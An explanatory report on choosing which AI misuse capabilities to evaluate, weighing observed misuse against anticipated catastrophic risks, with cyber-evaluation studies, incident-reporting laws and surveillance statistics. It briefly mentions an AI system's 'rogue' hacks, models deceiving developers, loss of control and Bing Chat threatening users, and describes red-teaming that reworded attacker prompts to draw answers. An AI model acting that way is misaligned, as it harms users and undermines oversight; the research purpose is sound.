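# Using observed misuse to decide which AI capabilities to evaluate

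## How evaluation priorities are set and where knowledge of misuse comes from

Before releasing a new AI model, developers test whether it could help someone cause harm, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run similar tests. These capability evaluations measure whether, and how well, a model can do a given task, in this case one that a criminal, a terrorist or a hostile state might want done. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes the possible misuses of a general-purpose system as "almost endless". Testing for all of them is impractical because specialists are scarce, careful experiments are slow, and every new model needs testing again, so someone has to choose which tasks to test.

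Evaluators do not test for misuses that nobody has listed. Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, and Sastry, then at OpenAI, give the example of an AI system with a synthetic voice and access to a radio. If nobody asks whether the system could break into air traffic control channels and cause accidents, red-teamers will not probe for the skills involved, and researchers will not test whether the voice fools pilots.

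### Kinds of evaluation

One worry is that a model might help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Evaluators can investigate this in several ways, which differ a good deal in cost and in what a result means.

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that software can score, such as a graduate biology exam. It is cheap to run, and anyone can repeat it on the next model. But the answers may have been in the model's training data, and passing a biology exam doesn't show that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

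In expert red-teaming, people who know the field try to get harmful help out of the model. They rephrase requests, work around its safeguards, give it extra tools or fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). If they succeed, the harmful help is obtainable, but failure is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because a better prompt might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry call this difficulty the capability elicitation problem.

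An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who have only the other tools available, such as a search engine. The difference between the groups is the uplift. Without the comparison group, an alarming result is hard to read. In a 2023 exercise that Goldstein and Sastry discuss, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and to give instructions for making them. The exercise drew attention from policymakers, but it did not check whether the students could have done as well with Google, and follow-up studies that measured uplift found a messier picture. (Those were the chatbots of 2023, and the results are no guide to current models.)

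Evaluators first have to turn a general fear into something they can measure. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators do this at Pattern Labs, a company that builds AI evaluations. They start with the decision the evaluation should inform, then write a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route, and what the AI would contribute. From the threat model they derive the critical capabilities, which are those that remove a bottleneck for the attacker, do the hardest part of the work, or let an attack grow in scale. Finally, they set a threshold above which they count the capability as dangerous, and they want experts to agree on it before anyone sees results.

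The choice of threat model largely determines what an evaluation tests. One worked example concerns software developers who have no security training and attack the critical infrastructure where they work. They lack the skill of moving from one machine to another inside the network, so the evaluation tests that skill, and the threshold is doing it without being detected by standard security software. General programming and researching the target from outside are not critical capabilities here, because these developers can already program and already work at the target. If the threat model had been about outsiders, researching the target might well have counted as a critical capability.

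### The Goldstein and Sastry framework

Goldstein and Sastry set out to estimate how likely people are to use a given system for a given malicious purpose. Their preliminary step, risk identification, is to list the possible malicious uses. To do this, they suggest asking experts, studying past incidents and misuse of related technologies, working through taxonomies of risk, looking at what worries policymakers, and threat modelling. Only the study of past incidents relies directly on what abusers have done.

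At the plausibility stage, evaluators then test whether X can do Y at all, even once. They usually do this by red-teaming, sometimes with other AI models doing the probing. They do not need definitive proof. For example, a model that designs novel harmless chemicals may plausibly design harmful ones. Goldstein and Sastry also suggest a safety margin, so that Y may count as plausible if a model nearly manages it and fine-tuning or better tools could close the gap.

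Performance means how well, how reliably and at what cost X does Y, and whether it beats the alternatives. Benchmarks, uplift trials, cost models and field experiments belong at this stage. In one field experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by humans and some by a language model. The offices answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often. Many experiments of this sort would be unethical, such as giving a propaganda agency a new model to see how well the agency uses it.

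At the observed use stage, researchers look for people actually doing Y with X to learn what they use it for, who they are and how often they do it. Suppose evaluators fear that terrorists will use a language model to invent a chemical weapon. Investigators might find terrorists using the model to plan the timing and logistics of an attack, which is a different application. They might also find that the party asking about chemistry is a state with little expertise of its own, which is a different actor. Frequency matters too, because one person who asks once poses a different risk from dozens of groups who routinely ask and follow up. Any of these findings could change what is worth testing next, so researchers also use them to revise the list of Ys.

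Goldstein and Sastry name three limits on what observed use can teach:

- **Incomplete and unrepresentative data.** Much misuse goes undetected. If the undetected cases differ systematically from the detected ones, the record has a selection effect, and collecting more cases of the kind already public may not remove it.
- **Ethics.** Evidence of real misuse comes from exposing people to harm, and those people may have had no say in the decision to release the model.
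- **Projection.** What people do with today's system may not carry over to the next one. An actor who found an earlier model useless may take up its successor.

The framework covers only likelihood. CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Goldstein works, notes in its summary that the framework leaves severity to other research. This is a large omission for setting priorities, because a rare misuse that could kill thousands may deserve a test before a common one that costs each victim fifty dollars.

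### Where observed misuse comes from

The richest source is misuse telemetry, which is what an AI provider learns about abuse from its own traffic. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. Fast classifiers screen requests and answers, slower and more thorough classifiers check the flagged exchanges, and providers periodically review the logs for patterns that the fast classifiers miss. Human investigators then separate real abuse from false alarms, and providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish selected cases.

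Telemetry covers only a provider's own service, not its competitors', and usually doesn't show what users do with the answers they get. Goldstein and Sastry point out that a single piece of text from an influence operation may look harmless until someone knows where it went. When they wrote, no third party verified that companies would catch particular misuses.

When anyone can download and run a model, its developer may have no traffic to monitor. Evidence of misuse then comes from open-source investigation, in which journalists and researchers piece a case together from public or leaked material. They read criminal forums, obtain chat logs and interview the people involved.

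Incident databases gather such reports. The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near misses, including submissions from the public, while the OECD's monitor scans the news. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) find that both capture only a fraction of AI harms and over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. They also warn that a rising count may not mean rising danger. The count depends on how readily people report incidents, on exposure (the amount of use in which the harm could occur) and on how often harm follows from a given amount of use.

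### Mandatory reports

Some governments now require developers to report incidents, though in December 2026 much of this law has yet to take effect.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom and how soon | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Main high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
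| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office, without undue delay | In application since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

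In the EU, it is unclear when providers of "high-risk" systems, those in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, must start reporting under Article 73. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice gave August 2026 as the start date. An amending law of July 2026 then postponed the main high-risk obligations, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date may formally be unchanged. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and few reports are likely before those rules apply. Under the same law, Article 73 reports from providers that only the AI Office supervises go to that office.

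California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final text of New York's law adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York opened a registration portal in November. Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

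These reports will probably add very little to knowledge of misuse, at least at first. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if they lead to death or injury. Another is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The last is harm from a catastrophic risk, which for human misuse chiefly means expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, on a scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than a billion dollars of damage. A provider does not have to report to California when it shuts down a fraud ring, or when it bans a user who was trying to make a nerve agent but had not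 yet hurt anyone.

The threshold has already excluded one prominent case, which did not involve human misuse. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that a hack by an OpenAI system fell outside the law. In November 2026 the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting, among many other changes, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), but these are proposals. SB 53 also exempts individual incident reports from the public records act and provides for an anonymized, aggregated summary each year from January 2027. Evaluators outside government may therefore find only a total, without learning which capability an attacker used.

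### Vocabulary from disease surveillance

Public health agencies have long had to set priorities from incomplete records. Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI monitoring has a similar problem, because the size of the population is unknown, exposure is hard to measure, and reporting is uneven.

A case definition is the written rule for what counts as a case. For measles, it might combine a rash and a fever with a laboratory result. AI incident records have no agreed equivalent, so totals can vary widely depending on what is counted. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But a few of the 2025 entries described harm across many users, so the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful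 conversations. To address this, they propose specifying in advance who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period.

Public health surveillance is passive when the health department waits for doctors and laboratories to send in reports, and active when its staff look for cases by telephoning clinics or searching records. Passive surveillance is cheaper but usually misses more. Sentinel surveillance relies on thorough reports from a small number of chosen sites, such as selected general practices during the flu season, to represent the rest. Incident databases are largely passive, while a provider's investigators do active surveillance on their own platform. The few companies that publish misuse reports somewhat resemble sentinel sites, but nobody selected them to be representative.

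The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has guidelines for judging surveillance systems. Two of the four qualities in them that matter most for misuse are sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system detects, and positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are true cases. Suppose 200 users of a service are trying to write ransomware, and its classifiers flag 1,000 accounts, 150 of which belong to those users. Sensitivity is 150/200, or 75%, and positive predictive value is 150/1,000, or 15%.

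The provider can work out the 15% positive predictive value by investigating the accounts it flagged. It cannot work out the 75% detection rate that way, because those investigations do not cover the 50 users it missed, though epidemiologists have methods for estimating the number of missed cases. Positive predictive value also falls when misuse is rarer. If only 20 users were writing ransomware, and the classifiers still caught three quarters of them and raised the same 850 false alarms, it would be 15/865, or under 2%.

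Representativeness is how accurately the recorded cases reflect all cases, in who is involved, where and when. A system can detect most cases and still be unrepresentative if the ones it misses are all of one kind, such as those involving the most skilled attackers. Timeliness is how quickly a response follows an event. Health agencies sometimes respond sooner by watching early signs such as pharmacy sales, a practice they call syndromic surveillance.

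There are three main positions on how evaluators should use a record of observed misuse. Under reactive prioritization, evaluators choose what to test based on misuse that providers, investigators and authorities have already observed. Under anticipatory prioritization, they choose based on threat models of severe misuse that nobody has yet observed. Under the combined position, they divide testing effort between observed and anticipated misuse by a rule they set in advance, which also states what evidence would change the division.

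## The case for following observed misuse

Supporters of reactive prioritization point out that a threat model is a guess about what criminals want, what they find difficult and which tools they would bother to learn. Security researchers tend to like hard technical problems, and they can easily imagine attackers who like them too. Records of abuse help to correct this bias. If a provider bans hundreds of fraudsters who used its chatbot to translate messages, and finds none who tried to clone a voice, evaluators learn something about fraud that they could not have worked out by reasoning alone.

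Observed misuse also shows, though less reliably, which AI capabilities attackers can use. An attack requires money, accounts, web addresses and often accomplices, besides the AI's help. A model may do one part of the work very well and still make no difference because attackers are stuck on another part. Testing the model alone won't reveal this. A group that repeatedly returns to the same model for the same task has probably found it useful, even if the provider never sees what happens next.

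Observed misuse is already harming people, whereas the harm in a threat model may never occur. People are losing their savings to scams this year, so an evaluator who spends a month on a known fraud technique can expect the results to help somebody. Evaluators who work from observed cases may also find out sooner when they have chosen the wrong capabilities, because new cases keep arriving. Threat models of rare disasters can be checked against far fewer cases, and analysts' forecasts of misuse have sometimes been wrong.

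### Capable models, few attacks

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two researchers at Cisco, make this case for cybersecurity in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They object to papers that treat a model's success at a hacking task as direct evidence of risk. Risk assessors normally identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how much harm it would do. Evaluators identify a hazard when they pick a capability to test. The test score is also some evidence of frequency, since attackers prefer tools that work. But frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool, and evaluators can learn very little from the score about how much harm would follow.

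Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more victims at once, needs little skill, or gets past existing defences at least as well as their current methods. The harm then depends on how capable and destructive those attackers are, whether the AI makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets people attack who could not before.

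The main example is phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models write such messages cheaply and well, so phishers seemed to have good reason to adopt them. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, yet the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, recorded a gradual increase until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free web addresses. Its counts then stayed roughly level into 2024. If phishers depended that much on free web addresses, they probably already had enough well-written emails.

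This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Complaint totals don't show how many messages a model wrote, and better writing could increase the money stolen per message without increasing the number of attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools. The counts also stop in 2024, so they are weak evidence of how phishers use 2026 models.

A better example of analysts misreading their adversaries comes from Cormac Herley, who argued in 2012 that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose. Only the most gullible people reply, so the scammer doesn't waste hours on someone who will get suspicious before paying. Researchers who test how fluent and convincing a model's emails are may therefore be measuring something these scammers don't want. Lukošiūtė and Swanda take up Herley's argument and suggest testing whether a model can write messages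 suspicious enough to pick out the right victims. An analyst who starts by asking what makes a good phishing email would probably never think of that test, but someone who reads a lot of real scam emails might.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also draw a warning from research on adversarial examples, which are images or other inputs with small, calculated changes that make a classifier misidentify them. The paper that launched the subject in 2013 has more than 18,000 citations, over 7,700 of them from work on adversarial examples in image classification. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a "striking absence" of documented cases in which criminals used such calculated changes to cause harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask. Some attacks may have gone undocumented, because a successful one might look like an ordinary error, but a serious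 threat would probably have left more evidence after a decade.

### A test modelled on real requests

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then built their own evaluation from observed misuse. AI developers had reported that attackers were using chatbots much as office workers do, to answer technical questions and fix faulty code. Existing tests mostly missed this. Some gave the model long puzzles to solve by itself, and others bluntly asked for things such as instructions for making money with ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays).

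They wrote 100 prompts using ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of real attackers' techniques. In one prompt, they asked whether part of the Linux file system could be searched for the keys that programs use to log in to services. They worded each prompt neutrally, as a real attacker might, and also wrote a version that revealed the malicious purpose. Then they ran the prompts on three leading models of the time: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

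The models answered 90% to 99% of the neutral prompts, 64% to 81% of the versions that revealed the purpose, and only 8% to 34% of a set of blunt cybercrime requests from HarmBench, an older benchmark. An evaluator who used only HarmBench would have concluded that these models refuse most attackers. The gap is good evidence that studying abusers improves a test. However, many of the neutral prompts have legitimate uses, and a model that refused them all would frustrate system administrators.

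Between 33% and 55% of the answers to the neutral prompts were correct. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the overall risk from these 2024 models to be moderate, because a chatbot of this quality sped up known techniques but did not let a novice carry out a whole attack or let an expert attack thousands of targets at once. They wrote that they would worry more if an openly downloadable model without safety training scored much higher, or if someone automated the later stages of a ransomware attack.

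Critics could reply that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so evaluators should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda raise this objection themselves, accept that their list of factors is incomplete, and answer that researchers with limited time have to choose somehow. They are right, but it does not follow that the choice should depend on observed misuse. They also recommend estimating the likelihood of adoption and the possible harm before building a test, which an evaluator can do for a misuse nobody has seen. Another of their proposals responds more clearly to observed misuse. They suggested testing how much language models help with ransomware because ransomware groups were already using the models to write code.

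### From 12,000 attempts to 50 tests

Google DeepMind has shown in detail how to get from a record of misuse to a set of tests. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. (Anthropic's study of banned accounts, by comparison, covers 832.) They mapped what attackers had tried onto a standard model of an attack, which has seven stages:

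1. Reconnaissance, or learning about the target.
2. Weaponization, or preparing the malicious software or other means of attack.
3. Delivery to the target.
4. Exploitation, or using a weakness to get in.
5. Installation of something that keeps the way in open.
6. Command and control, or communicating with the machines under attack.
7. Actions on objectives, such as stealing files.

Attackers often wanted help with mundane tasks. They looked up published software flaws, researched the staff of target organisations, asked for help with scripts and tried to automate copying emails from hacked Gmail accounts.

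Rodriguez and colleagues next chose the kinds of attack to represent. They combined the misuse record with a public list of significant cyber incidents and with case files from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. They favoured attacks that were common, that did serious damage and that AI seemed likely to make easier or faster. This gave them seven patterns:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
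- denial of service, which floods a site with traffic until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks, which use a flaw that defenders do not yet know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit

All seven are older than language models, and a competent security analyst would probably have listed most of them without seeing any AI misuse. The 12,000 attempts were more useful for showing where in an attack people use AI.

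Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most. They studied Mandiant's reconstructions of attacks and asked ten Google experts in offensive security to estimate the cost of thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security specialist of median skill would need without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a $500,000 salary and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

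Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and averaged about 36% of the resources. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged about 19%. Exploitation was a bottleneck in four and averaged just under 10%, though some of the work of preparing an exploit falls under weaponization. These figures are rough because only one or two experts estimated the resources for each attack, with a colleague checking the result.

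To test the bottleneck skills, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, which had kept them private so that models could not have been trained on the answers. Most evaluations of this kind are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must attack a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. In this test, the model had 30 turns at each challenge and could run one command per turn.

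Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy, 4 of the 28 medium and 1 of the 12 hard. The score is now only of historical interest, because the strongest models of December 2026 are far better at attacking computer systems.

The differences between skills are more useful. The model succeeded 40% of the time at operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is behind an attack), 30% at developing malware, 11% at reconnaissance (gathering information) and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues found that other evaluators had focused on exploiting vulnerabilities and had often neglected evasion, persistence (keeping access once inside) and reconnaissance. So the model did best at tasks that evaluators seldom set. It did poorly at reconnaissance, but that stage is still worth testing because attackers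 were already using AI for it and the experts had found it expensive.

Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation, in which statisticians price the same basket of groceries every month. They propose to keep estimating what a basket of typical attacks would cost someone who has the latest AI. They have not yet produced these estimates, and their published results are mainly success rates on puzzles, which indicate savings only indirectly. They intend to update the basket as misuse changes. Google continues to publish new material for this, most recently in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini.

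The method combines observed misuse with judgement, and it is probably better for that. People have to judge how severe an attack would be and how much AI would be likely to help, and the experts estimated the cost of attacks that Rodriguez and colleagues had picked for being exceptionally damaging. The misuse record also has an obvious gap, because it includes Gemini use by hacking groups that Google already knew about and could easily miss groups that Google had not identified or that used a different model.

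### How defenders rank software flaws

Computer security offers a much larger test of whether to follow observed attacks. MITRE published 25,068 new software vulnerabilities in 2022, and companies cannot fix them all. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which fixed a median of 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities a month. But attackers ignore most vulnerabilities. Between July 2016 and December 2022, networks of sensors recorded attempts to exploit only 12,243 of the 192,035 published vulnerabilities, or 6.4%.

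One way defenders can decide what to fix first is by theoretical severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its base score, out of 10, reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage that could do. The base score does not change with later events, such as someone publishing working attack code.

Defenders can instead fix the flaws that attackers are known to have used. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of these, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, and directs federal agencies to fix them.

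The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts the probability that someone will try to exploit a given software flaw in the next 30 days. It is run by FIRST, an international forum of security teams. Volunteers develop it by training a machine learning model on past attacks. The third version uses 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw, including its age, the software's maker and whether attack code is public.

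Jacobs and colleagues compare these approaches by their efficiency and coverage. Efficiency is the share of fixed flaws that attackers exploit, and coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the defender fixes. If a company fixes 100 flaws and attackers exploit 150, including 60 of the ones it fixed, its efficiency is 60% and its coverage is 40%. In disease surveillance, the equivalent measures are positive predictive value and sensitivity, respectively.

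Jacobs and colleagues applied each rule to the flaws on record on 1 December 2022, then used sensor data to check which of those flaws attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days.

| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all published flaws to fix | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Everything on the KEV list | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
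| EPSS (version 3) probability of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| EPSS (version 3), with the same effort as the CVSS rule | About 15% | 24.1% | 90.4% |

Theoretical severity was a poor guide to which flaws would be attacked. A defender who followed the CVSS rule would have spent about 94% of the effort on flaws that nobody attacked that month, and would still have missed two thirds of the flaws that were attacked. Lowering the threshold to a CVSS score of 7 raises coverage to 82%, but the defender then has to fix 58% of all published flaws, compared with 7% for the same coverage using EPSS.

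The KEV list, the most literal way of following observed abuse, was efficient but left out about 94% of the flaws under attack. Even the crude strategy of fixing whatever Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit, can exploit did better on both measures, with an efficiency of 60.5% and a coverage of 14.9%. An AI evaluator who tested only for confirmed kinds of misuse might similarly waste few tests but miss most of what abusers do.

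The comparison is somewhat biased toward EPSS. The same sensor networks supplied both its training data and its test data. Jacobs and colleagues also counted any recorded attempt as exploitation, even if it failed or the target did not have the flaw, which makes a short list of confirmed cases look worse. But at equal effort EPSS had nearly three times the coverage of CVSS, and these problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

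The figures are also old. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) describes regular retraining of the EPSS model, and FIRST released a fourth version in March 2025.

For AI evaluators, EPSS is the most encouraging part of this record, because it uses observed attacks to predict attacks on flaws that nobody has exploited yet. But as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains, EPSS does not estimate how much damage an attack would do. It also cannot score a flaw that nobody has disclosed. Its sensors mostly monitor equipment that faces the public internet, so they are poor at detecting attacks on factory controls or medical devices, where an attack might kill someone.

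An equivalent for AI misuse would also be hard to build. Jacobs and colleagues had an official list of flaws and 6.4 million dated observations of attempts to exploit them. Nobody has an official list of ways to misuse a language model, and the providers that hold the best records of abuse publish only selected cases.

### Child abuse imagery and the UK testing law

Some harms are so clearly happening already that evaluators hardly need a forecast. Offenders use AI to make sexual images of children, often starting from photographs of real children. Until recently, UK law made it hard to test whether a model could do this, because a successful test would produce an illegal image. In November 2025, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that companies were "legally blocked" from testing or faced "significant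 legal risk", so they could not tell when their safeguards failed.

The government announced a change to the law that month, along with new figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds such images and works to have them removed. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives 199 reports of AI-generated material for January to October 2024 and 426 for the same months of 2025. Each report is a web page that may hold one image or many. But the number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560.

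The number of reports doubled while the number of images fell slightly, so an evaluator's view of whether the problem was growing would have depended on which count they followed. The content of the images is more informative than either total. The number of images in the most severe legal category rose from 2,621 to 3,086, and the number of images of children under three rose from 5 to 92.

The IWF (2026) found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (6,310 compared with 4,512; Pandey, 2026). These figures are not comparable with the earlier counts because they cover only still images, according to a Ukrainian news item (InternetUA, 2026). The same item says that a removal service had received 420 reports from children who believed someone had faked or altered images of them to look explicit, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

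The rising counts helped make the case for testing but did not start it. Hanson's letter shows that the bill already contained a power to authorise tests for child abuse images before the November announcement. The amendment widened that power to cover other material, such as advice on grooming children, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent. The UK AI Security Institute helped shape the legislation, according to its *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, and has published with Thorn, a child protection organisation, a safety protocol for developers.

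The testing provisions are now in section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. The section lets the Secretary of State make regulations that create a defence for people he or she has authorised, and attach conditions and fees. A developer or charity that wants to run these tests therefore has no protection under the new defence until the regulations are made and it has its own authorisation.

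## The case for testing misuse that has not yet been seen

If evaluators overlook a fraud technique this year, it will probably turn up among next year's cases, and they can test for it then. Supporters of anticipatory prioritization argue that the worst harms don't allow such correction. After an engineered pandemic, evaluators would know which capability they should have tested, but people would already have died. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write of such severe risks that developers "cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild" before deciding on safeguards.

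The size of the possible loss matters too. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion in economic damage and lost life and health. If AI misuse had a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a loss that large, the expected cost would be $1.6 billion a year, far more than a test costs. That probability is hypothetical, and nobody can yet measure the real one from experience.

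Past misuse also involved weaker models than the ones evaluators will test. Goldstein and Sastry listed this among the limits of observed use, and it matters more when models improve quickly. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete alone was doubling every few months, a finding Carter Musheno cites in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). If that length doubles every four months, a model misused a year ago could handle tasks only an eighth as long as current models can.

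Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that after people download a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor use, update filters or withdraw the model. Malicious users can also train away its refusals. OpenAI therefore tested gpt-oss-120b for biological risk before releasing its weights in August 2025, when there was no misuse of the model to learn from. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, though other downloadable models already scored about as well.

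Misuse of closed models may not give much warning either. Zhang writes that downloadable models have been catching up with the best closed ones, and cites an estimate that they trail by six months to a year. If investigators take longer than that to notice a new kind of misuse and publish their findings, the capability behind it may already be in downloadable models, which nobody can withdraw.

### The evidence dilemma

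The International AI Safety Report calls the underlying problem the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm comes. Shah and colleagues apply the term to developers, who have to research and prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence that a model has a dangerous capability. Capability tests ease the dilemma somewhat, since they can produce evidence before anyone is hurt.

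In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticize politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of harm before governments regulate AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took roughly this position when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will keep neglecting the same risks.

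Some of the bias comes from companies, which choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that led to it. AI companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who study AI's risks. Other bias comes from measurement. Researchers can easily catch a model making openly hostile remarks about a group and train it to stop, but the subtler prejudices that remain are much harder to measure.

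The most important bias here is toward harms that have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions, and that record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before the tenth, in 1986, when it broke apart shortly after launch. Casper and colleagues use the case to show how a good record can mislead people until the day of the disaster. The example is strong, but it also gives some support to relying on observed evidence. Engineers had seen damage to the booster seals on earlier shuttle flights, so someone who tracked near misses as well as disasters would have had evidence of the danger.

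Casper and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess risks, keep records or report incidents. Weak evidence can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They answer the objection that the paperwork would burden developers by saying that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it.

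This argument applies fairly well to capability tests, which also produce evidence and don't by themselves restrict anyone. But Casper and colleagues can treat process rules as a small burden, and evaluators can't assume the same of tests. A biologist who spends three months testing for a hypothetical weapon can't spend that time on a harm that is already happening. Casper and colleagues show that evaluators shouldn't wait for victims before testing for a danger, but not how many of the available tests should go to dangers that don't yet have victims.

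A threat model can also help investigators find misuse that is already happening. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on the ozone hole, where scientists looked for damage because they had predicted it. Similarly, AI providers' classifiers detect the kinds of abuse they are trained to detect, so a provider that had never considered biological weapons could easily have no record of people trying to make them.

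### What an empty record can rule out

If nobody has recorded a case of some kind of misuse in *n* years, the 95% upper bound on its annual rate is about 3/*n*. This assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of no events in *n* years is then e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or just under 3.

Three years without an event are compatible with a rate of one event a year, and ten such years with a rate of 0.3 a year, or one event every three or four years. These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate may be zero.

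If investigators detect only a share *d* of events, they record events at a rate of λd, and the bound rises to 3/(nd).

| Years without a recorded case | All events detected | Half detected | One in ten detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year | 6 a year | 30 a year |
| 3 | 1 a year | 2 a year | 10 a year |
| 10 | 0.3 a year | 0.6 a year | 3 a year |

Even the upper bounds in the left-hand column offer little reassurance about catastrophes. An attack that kills a million people would be a grave risk even if it happened only once a century. Lowering the upper bound to that rate would take 300 years with perfect detection and no such attack, and chatbots have been in wide use for only about four.

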